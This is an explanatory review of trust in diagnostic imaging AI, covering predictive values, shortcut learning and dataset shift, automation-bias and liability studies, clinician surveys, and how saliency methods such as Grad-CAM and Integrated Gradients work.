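# Explanations, uncertainty displays and audit trails as grounds for trusting diagnostic AI

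## What a diagnostic AI tool shows a clinician, and what it means to trust it

Diagnostic AI is software that lists the abnormalities a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, may show. A clinician (a radiologist, another physician, a radiographer, or a nurse) still makes the decision and is responsible for it. The clinician therefore has to decide in each case how closely to follow the AI advice, meaning the finding, score, or both that the tool shows for that patient.

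Three measures are meant to give people grounds for trusting diagnostic AI. Explanations give a reason for each result, most often as a saliency map, a heatmap marking the image regions thought to have driven the output. Uncertainty displays show how unsure the tool is about the current patient, which helps only if its scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the finding is present. Audit trails are time-stamped, tamper-resistant records that let outsiders check the data that went into a model and every later change to the model. Whether any of these measures works depends on what the tool shows the clinician and how that output goes wrong.

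### From image to flag

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes a tool in routine use at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. When a patient in the emergency department has a chest X-ray, the image goes to the hospital's picture archive, and the software (hChestXR, from the Istanbul company Hevi AI) picks it up automatically. It computes a confidence score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and fracture. If a score is above 50, the software flags the finding and draws a coloured box over the suspect region. It doesn't show scores of 50 or less, so a clinician can't tell a 49 from a 2. The whole process took a median of four minutes.

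One patient was a 25-year-old man who was short of breath. The tool gave his X-ray a score of 91 for pneumothorax within two minutes, and a CT scan 71 minutes after the X-ray confirmed the condition. An emergency physician who later read the same X-ray for the study, without the AI advice or any clinical information, saw no pneumothorax. In a 58-year-old man with a cough, the physician found a partly collapsed area of lung that the tool had not flagged, and CT confirmed the finding.

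Details vary by product. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, for example, covers ten findings and provides a score from 0 to 100 for each, along with a heatmap (*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, 2025).

The scores come from a neural network. Hevi AI treats its network's design and training data as proprietary, but *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a research model of a common type whose details are public. The software shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through many layers, each of which computes patterns from the output of the layer before. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each finding. Nearly seven million adjustable parameters determine that number. To set them, the researchers started with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, fed it X-rays with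 labels such as "pneumonia", and let an algorithm adjust the parameters until the scores fitted the labels. Most of the labels came from other software that had scanned the radiologists' written reports. This procedure does not require the patterns the network computes to be medical ones.

The manufacturer usually chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of changing it at a Munich university hospital. At the default threshold of 0.145, the tool detected 46.8% of pleural effusions in outpatients. At 0.009 it would have detected 87.2%, but the share of outpatient films flagged would have risen from 10.6% to 44.0%.

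### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. A clinician looking at a flag needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the finding. This share depends on how common the finding is.

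Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 10% have the finding. The tool flags 90 of the 100 who have it and also 90 of the 900 who do not, so a flag is right 50% of the time. Now let 1% have it. The tool flags 9 of the 10 patients with the finding and 99 of the 990 without, and only 9 flags in 108 are right, about 8%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

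The tool is the same in both cases. An unflagged patient in the second group is almost certainly free of the finding (891 out of 892 are), mostly because few patients in that group have it.

Real figures show the same effect. Zech and colleagues took a pneumonia model trained at one hospital and set its threshold to catch 95% of cases at each of two hospitals. Specificity was similarly poor at both, 25% and 21%. But only 1.5% of flags were right at the hospital where about 1% of films showed pneumonia, compared with 40% at the hospital where about a third did. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, and Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* that at such rates even a very accurate test produces more false alarms than true ones.

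Clinicians may also need to treat one tool's flags very differently depending on the finding. In Mardin, 59 of the 61 pneumothorax flags were right, compared with 58 of the 93 flags for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Damar and Yaman warn that these proportions hold only for their patients, all of whom were ill enough for someone to order a CT scan. A larger share of the flags would be false in ordinary emergency X-rays.

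### Shortcuts and dataset shift

Sensitivity and specificity often change when the patients change, although they have been treated as fixed so far. The pneumonia model is an example of one reason this happens.

Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on films from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Their yardstick was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new films from the two training hospitals the model reached 0.931. On the Indiana films it reached 0.815. (Testing a model on patients from places that supplied no training data, as with Indiana, is called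 external validation.)

Oddly, 0.931 is also higher than the same model's result at either training hospital alone, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pooling the two made the task easier because 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai carried a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% at NIH. A model that could identify the hospital a film came from could therefore score well from that alone. Ranking films by hospital, without using the image, gives 0.861.

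The researchers trained a second network to identify where a film came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left or right. But most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it, possibly because of differences in equipment or image compression. Features like these, which correlate with the disease in the training data but aren't signs of it, are called shortcuts.

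A network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model used that information. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence in a further experiment, which showed that the model relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. They drew training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia prevalence of 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there could be partly chance, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is far too large for chance to explain.

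A model can learn shortcuts even if it is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. Some shortcuts might also go undetected in external validation. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a model that detects tubes would do well on films from almost any hospital but would miss the condition in newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

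Shortcuts cause harm when the data change. Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use, and it can make a tool's output unreliable even without a shortcut. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI silently at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. The tool marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was as high as before, so it still ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong, and the team changed it after about two weeks. In the older data, the recall rate was 10.9% with a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% with an older one from the same manufacturer. Nobody could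 have detected these shifts by looking at one woman's result.

### Trust and reliance

A clinician sees a flag on the screen and knows that flags are sometimes wrong. What would it mean to trust the tool well?

Trust is an attitude. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) follows the human-factors researchers Lee and See in defining it as the expectation that something will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the advice. The two usually go together, but not always. Two of the radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm flag they doubted, for fear of the legal consequences, which would be reliance with very little trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in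 AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust, on average, in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires some ability to tell them apart. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and argue that questionnaires about trust are no substitute for measuring it. Counting how often people agree with the tool is no substitute either, since they may have reached the same answer on their own.

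For that reason, many experiments ask for a decision both before and after showing the advice. Küper and colleagues did this with 223 dermatologists, who had to call skin lesions benign or malignant. On 1,384 occasions, a dermatologist began with the wrong answer and then saw correct advice. They switched only 139 times (10%), which shows substantial underreliance. When they began with the right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 85.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because people who so seldom change their minds would keep most of their right answers whatever the advice. Overall, they relied slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice, and the tool raised their accuracy by about one percentage point.

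*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known demonstration of overreliance. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers then deliberately showed wrong suggestions for 12 of the remaining 40.

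| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong, though there were only five such readers. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

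The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how any product performs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a tool in clinical use would make, and that the answers did not affect any patient's care. The percentages compare cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, not reading with the tool to reading without it. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how much it would do so in a working clinic.

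Experiments with commercial tools also show this susceptibility, though less uniformly. Kim and colleagues showed nine radiologists brain scans with and without the marks of an aneurysm detector. Where the detector had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63% of readings without the tool and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. In mammography, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers assessed 60 cases, first unaided and then with a commercial tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. On its false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Missing flags therefore did more harm than false ones,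 at least in this small set of deliberately difficult cases. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Dratsch suggested, in the RSNA release, that showing the system's confidence or teaching users how it reasons might protect them. Asking clinicians whether they trust the tool more will not show whether these measures work. If a tool's advice is right for 90 patients in 100, and clinicians follow it 70% of the time whether or not it is right, they accept 63 pieces of right advice and 7 of wrong advice. If a new feature merely makes the tool look more trustworthy, so that they follow it 90% of the time, they accept 81 and 9. Underreliance falls and overreliance rises, but the clinicians are no better at telling which advice to reject. Their accuracy may well improve if the tool is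 better than they are, but telling them to follow it more often would have the same effect.

A measure should therefore be judged by whether it improves reliance, not whether it raises trust. An explanation or uncertainty display improves reliance if clinicians who see it accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice, or reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. An audit trail would have to work earlier and less directly, by giving a hospital grounds to keep a faulty model's output from being shown to clinicians, or to stop using the model on patients for whom it is unfit.

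## What clinicians ask for, and what moves their trust

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care and emergency clinicians what would help them judge an AI tool. In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. According to the summary in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), the pathologists wanted to know not only the tool's accuracy but also what kind of data it was trained on and how readily it calls something cancer, neither of which can be learned from a heatmap over one patient's slide.

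### Stated needs

In more recent interviews, clinicians also wanted to know what to do with a tool's output. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts at Dutch academic and specialist centres. The clinicians wanted to know which patients a tool was suited to, where it fell short, and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance metrics and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). One expert said that doctors know a higher AUC is better, but that most probably think the figure applies equally to every patient. The pneumonia model's worse performance in Indiana is a reason to doubt that assumption.

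Some of the Dutch clinicians experimented to find out how a tool behaved. With an unusually fit 80-year-old, one of them would enter an age of 70 to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This works for a model that takes a few typed values, but a radiologist can't retype an X-ray, and has to learn an imaging tool's habits from one case after another. (Only one of the eight clinicians was a radiologist, and 18 of the 26 whom the researchers invited declined.)

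Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a tool themselves, so they left that to developers, review boards and regulators, though not always happily. One complained that the European rules for medical devices had no real step for clinical validation, and wanted something like the phased trials used for drugs.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI on chest X-rays for four years. The radiologists considered the heatmap and the confidence level essential. They also wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity and which findings it handled badly. Many preferred to read the film before switching on the heatmap. They asked for labels showing which finding each marked region belonged to,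 and for a quick way to report recurring mistakes, such as false alarms over nipple shadows and ECG leads. One was wary of flags for tuberculosis because the tool doesn't use the patient's history.

The AI experts agreed with much of this but also wanted to give users details of the training data and explicit warnings about borderline results. One pointed out that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

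The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps, confidence information and feedback, so these topics predictably dominated the answers. The details of the answers are probably more informative. For example, a radiologist who wants to hide the heatmap until after a first reading is asking for both information and protection from the tool's influence.

Surveys are less consistent on how much explanations matter. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people they describe as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Of the 33, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above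 explainability as factors in trust, although respondents still consistently asked for explanations.

These results are compatible because clinicians can agree that explanations are important without giving up anything else, whereas ranking requires them to choose. But both samples are small. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues also recruited in only one Spanish region, Navarra, and did so by email, so people already interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

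### What shifts the ratings

People don't always know what influences them, so Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, tried to measure the influences on trust instead of asking about them. 275 Spanish health professionals each rated 16 vignettes, or short imaginary scenarios, involving a clinical AI. The vignettes varied three features related to outcomes (the tool's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five related to process (familiarity of the interface, explainability, team agreement, supervision and personalisation of the tool). A statistical model then estimated how strongly each feature affected trust.

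A familiar interface had a coefficient of 0.71, team consensus 0.64 and explainability 0.63. Stated accuracy had a coefficient of 0.10, so explainability affected trust about six times as much. The five process features together accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, compared with the 62.5% expected if they and the three outcome features had all mattered equally. Demographic details were a poor guide to a person's initial trust, so a hospital couldn't easily guess which staff were likely to trust a tool too much.

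If these results carry over to practice, clinicians' trust is a poor sign that a measure works. A familiar interface is no evidence that the tool is right about the patient. Team consensus is better evidence, provided the colleagues reached their views independently. Whether an explanation helps depends on whether it reflects what the model did and whether the clinician can spot an error in it.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which reports two vignette experiments on patients' trust, acknowledges that such scenarios are hypothetical and lack the complexity of real consultations. The result for accuracy needs particular care because the coefficient depends on how much accuracy differs between the vignettes. A change from 90% to 92% would probably shift trust very little, while one from 60% to 95% might shift it a lot.

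Clinicians reading a vignette are also only told how accurate the tool is. One of the Thai radiologists said that trust depends on accuracy, but she had spent four years seeing how often a tool was right. Clinicians may care a great deal about accuracy they have observed and very little about a quoted percentage.

Performance figures can reduce trust, and explanations don't always increase it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians' average trust rating was 4.95 when the screen showed the Centor score, an established tally of signs and symptoms, 4.65 when it showed performance figures for the AI, and 4.62 when it showed how much each feature had contributed to the AI's result. A fall in trust isn't necessarily bad, since people who learn that a tool makes mistakes ought to trust it less.

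Clinicians can also like explanations without trusting the tool. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer treatment. They generally favoured explanations but remained sceptical. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, by contrast, radiology residents who used AI to score chest X-rays said the tool's explanatory map helped to build trust, rating it 5 out of 7 on average. Yet most of them looked mainly at the score and the confidence values, and only one focused mainly on the map. The map's presence may have reassured residents who were paying more attention to the other outputs.

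### The display people like and the display that helps

Wagner and Schlippe also asked their respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, several ways of presenting an AI diagnosis of a chest X-ray. The table gives the average ratings for four of these presentations. A bounding box is a rectangle around the suspect area.

| Display with the diagnosis | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
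|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Bounding box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap did worse than no explanation on every measure except completeness. This is odd given how highly the Thai radiologists valued heatmaps, but only about 12% of Wagner and Schlippe's respondents worked in radiology, and most had little or no experience of AI diagnosis. The heatmaps used may also have been poor.

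The respondents then judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. Across all the displays, 50% trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the favourite, the box and report, 32% of the resulting diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. With so few cases per display, the differences between displays could easily come from the choice of X-rays. The respondents also never read the X-rays without AI advice, so their error rate without it is unknown. Still, users can rate a display as understandable even though many of them accept wrong diagnoses when using it.

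Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, compared preference with performance more directly. Ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses (small and larger growths) on 140 chest X-rays, 81 with a confirmed nodule and 59 normal. They read the films without AI output and with three versions of it, waiting four weeks between readings so that they would be less likely to remember a film. The AUCs below are for the radiologists' own readings, not the AI's.

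| What the radiologist saw | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 |

Eight of the ten preferred the version that combined text, score and overlay, but only the text-only version produced a statistically significant improvement over reading without AI. The lower figures for the other two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that scores or overlays do harm. It does show that the radiologists couldn't tell which display was helping them. The experiment can't settle which display is best, because it tested only ten readers, most of them experienced, on one type of abnormality. But a hospital that followed these readers' majority preference would have passed over the only version with a demonstrated benefit.

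### Living with a tool

Clinicians who use a tool every day have other complaints, many of which have little to do with explanations. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US service. The service had given them CINA, a commercial tool from Avicenna.ai that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans.

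Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% agreed that the time spent checking them outweighed the tool's benefits. Just 10.8% said the tool made them faster. In their comments, radiologists blamed many of the false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and on streaks or blurring in the image. Some also complained that the output arrived after they had dictated their report, so even a perfect explanation would have come too late. About 29% recommended keeping the tool.

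About half of the radiologists (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, while 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The same survey suggests that disagreement still influences them. Frequent false alarms made 30.8% second-guess their decisions, and 35.4% thought the tool reduced their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Without that influence, the tool would be almost useless for catching mistakes, since it can only correct a radiologist who disagrees with it. The Thai radiologists said they looked again at any spot where the AI marked something unexpected, which is a sensible middle course.

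Clinicians' accounts of their own scepticism are weak evidence of how they behave. Only 6.2% of the teleradiologists admitted to looking less carefully at scans the AI had marked negative, and Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that people may under-report behaviour that reflects badly on them professionally. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions swayed even very experienced readers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

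### Fear of being sued

Of the teleradiologists, 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. One was afraid that its output "could potentially 'frame' me". The worry is that a radiologist will dismiss a flag that turns out to be right, and the patient's lawyer will show it to a jury.

Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an experiment described in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants decided whether a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer had met the duty of care. Some were told that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. Two further groups also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

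| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50–56% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it | 50–56% | 65.2% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

An AI that missed the same abnormality as the radiologist did not by itself significantly change jurors' judgments. But jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for the same error if the AI had found the abnormality, so the fear of overriding a flag has some basis.

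Legal risk also gives clinicians a reason to follow flags they believe are false. An unnecessary follow-up scan takes the patient's time and money and may expose them to radiation, but the radiologist may see it as legally safer, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues said. This pressure increases reliance on both correct and incorrect flags, and a better heatmap wouldn't remove it.

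Information about error rates did make jurors more lenient. The last row of the table gives the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Another group heard that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50%). These jurors were also less likely to side with the patient, presumably because they could see why a competent radiologist might dismiss a flag.

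Real trials may turn out differently, because the participants answered a single yes-or-no question and knew far less about the case than a jury would. Both cases involved a missed abnormality, so they provide no evidence about how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false positive from the AI and harmed a patient.

A hospital would have to know the tool's error rates before it could use them in its defence. These rates vary with how common the condition is, so figures from a manufacturer's test on other patients could be badly wrong for the hospital's own. Someone would have to keep the tool's results, find out which patients had the condition, and count the errors.

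## The case for explaining each result, and how explanations are made

Error rates may help a radiologist in court, but she can't tell from them which flags are wrong. Even if she knows that half of a tool's flags are false alarms, she still has to judge each one. Supporters of explanations argue that she can judge a flag responsibly only if she can check the grounds for it.

### Answering for a decision

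Several authors discussed in *Ethics of AI in Radiology* hold that radiologists remain responsible even if the output comes from a black box, a model whose reasoning no user can follow. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for clinicians, compares such an output to a pathology report containing only the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Few surgeons would operate on the basis of that report without knowing what the pathologist saw.

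Clinicians most obviously need explanations when they disagree with the tool. Suppose a tool flags a pneumothorax on a film where the radiologist sees none. If she has only a score, she can accept the flag, ignore it or order a CT scan, with little medical reason to prefer one over another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications on whether clinicians need explanations, quotes an author who calls this a "rationally irresolvable situation". If the tool also marks the edge of the right lung, she can look there again and may find a thin rim of air she had missed, or a fold of skin that resembles one.

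Other authors in the review argue that doctors owe reasons to patients as well. A patient who understands how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis may find it easier to accept and be more willing to have treatment. The 34 publications reach no consensus, and Blackman and Veerapen themselves doubt that a clinician needs the tool's reasons to act responsibly.

The mark on the lung edge helps the radiologist even if that region had little to do with the model's score, because she can judge the film for herself. Checking the model is harder because the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation the model performed. The 2026 review contrasts this with plausibility, which is agreement with what a clinician would expect. A heatmap centred on a metal marker may be faithful despite being implausible. Clinicians can't tell just by looking whether a plausible heatmap,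 such as one centred on a tumour, is faithful.

### Right for the wrong reason

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and used explanation methods to find out what the models had learned.

Their first training set followed common practice. The films showing COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images taken from journal figures and websites, while the films without it came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated patients with COVID-19 from patients without it. The models did very well on new films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Spain.

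A loss like that is a sign of shortcuts but doesn't identify them, so the researchers made saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the tokens that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the journal figures, or the corners of the image. The team also trained image-generating networks to make films of patients without COVID-19 resemble films of patients with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed tokens and altered the borders of the film.

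The researchers then confirmed their suspicions by editing films. In one test, they swapped the tokens between a COVID-positive film and a negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size, at most 4 in 1,000 swaps had a larger effect.

Testing at another hospital might not have revealed all of this. Patients stood differently in COVID-19 films than in other films in both the American-based and the Spanish collections, so a model could use posture as a shortcut and still do well on films from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

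Their experiment is good evidence that explanations help people inspect a model before anyone uses it, but much weaker evidence for showing a heatmap with each result. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the people using the explanations were researchers who built and audited hundreds of models, including two medical students taking doctorates in computer science. They could compare maps across many films and edit the films to test a hunch. A radiologist with one patient and one heatmap can do neither, although a bright spot over a token should make her suspicious.

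Explanations can also help developers repair a model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and found from heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the image search results they used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

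### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, the method behind those heatmaps, is now the most common in this field. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, and no other method appeared in more than nine.

Grad-CAM usually works on the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. This layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map corresponds to one pattern the network has learned, and the number in each cell is higher where that pattern is stronger. The grids are coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, they were 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide.

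To explain one finding, the software takes the network's raw score for it, *y*, before the network converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each map. The average is that map's weight, and it is negative if the pattern counts against the finding.
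3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, where A^k is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it:

weight α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

ReLU is the operation in the last step, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

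A small example shows what this step removes. Suppose the finding is pleural effusion and the network has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2. Map 1 responds to haziness. Map 2 responds to a sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, which fluid would normally blur. The gradients in map 1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The gradients in map 2 are all −1, so its weight is −1.

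| Quarter of the film | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 1 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The total with the largest magnitude is the −2 in the lower right, where the sharp angle counts against an effusion. The finished heatmap leaves this quarter blank, just like the upper left, where neither pattern is present. A clinician would see two warm areas but not the evidence against an effusion.

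Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because, in photographs, they probably belong to some other object, such as a dog beside the cat being identified. This reasoning suits X-rays less well, because a radiologist often rules out a disease by noting that something looks normal. The same paper describes a variant that reverses the gradients. In this example it gives 0, 0, 0 and 2, marking only the lower right, so a tool would need to show both maps to give a clinician the evidence for and against a finding.

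### Other ways to measure influence

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, so it can mislead when a score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so a method that used the gradient alone would give the input no credit for the score.

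Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and gradually turns it into the real one, collecting gradients along the way:

credit for pixel i = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient for pixel i along the way

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole score. The credits for all the pixels always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

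The choice of baseline matters in radiology because the formula gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline value. Air looks black on an X-ray, so with a black baseline, the air that reveals a pneumothorax could get little or no credit. DeGrave and colleagues used a version called Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19.

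Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the score changes, so they need no gradients. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one patch at a time and measures how far the score falls. LIME divides the image into irregular regions, hides many different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment fairly between partners. It estimates how much each region adds to the score, averaged over the different orders in which the regions could appear. All three can run on a model whose internal workings are secret. However, a film with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

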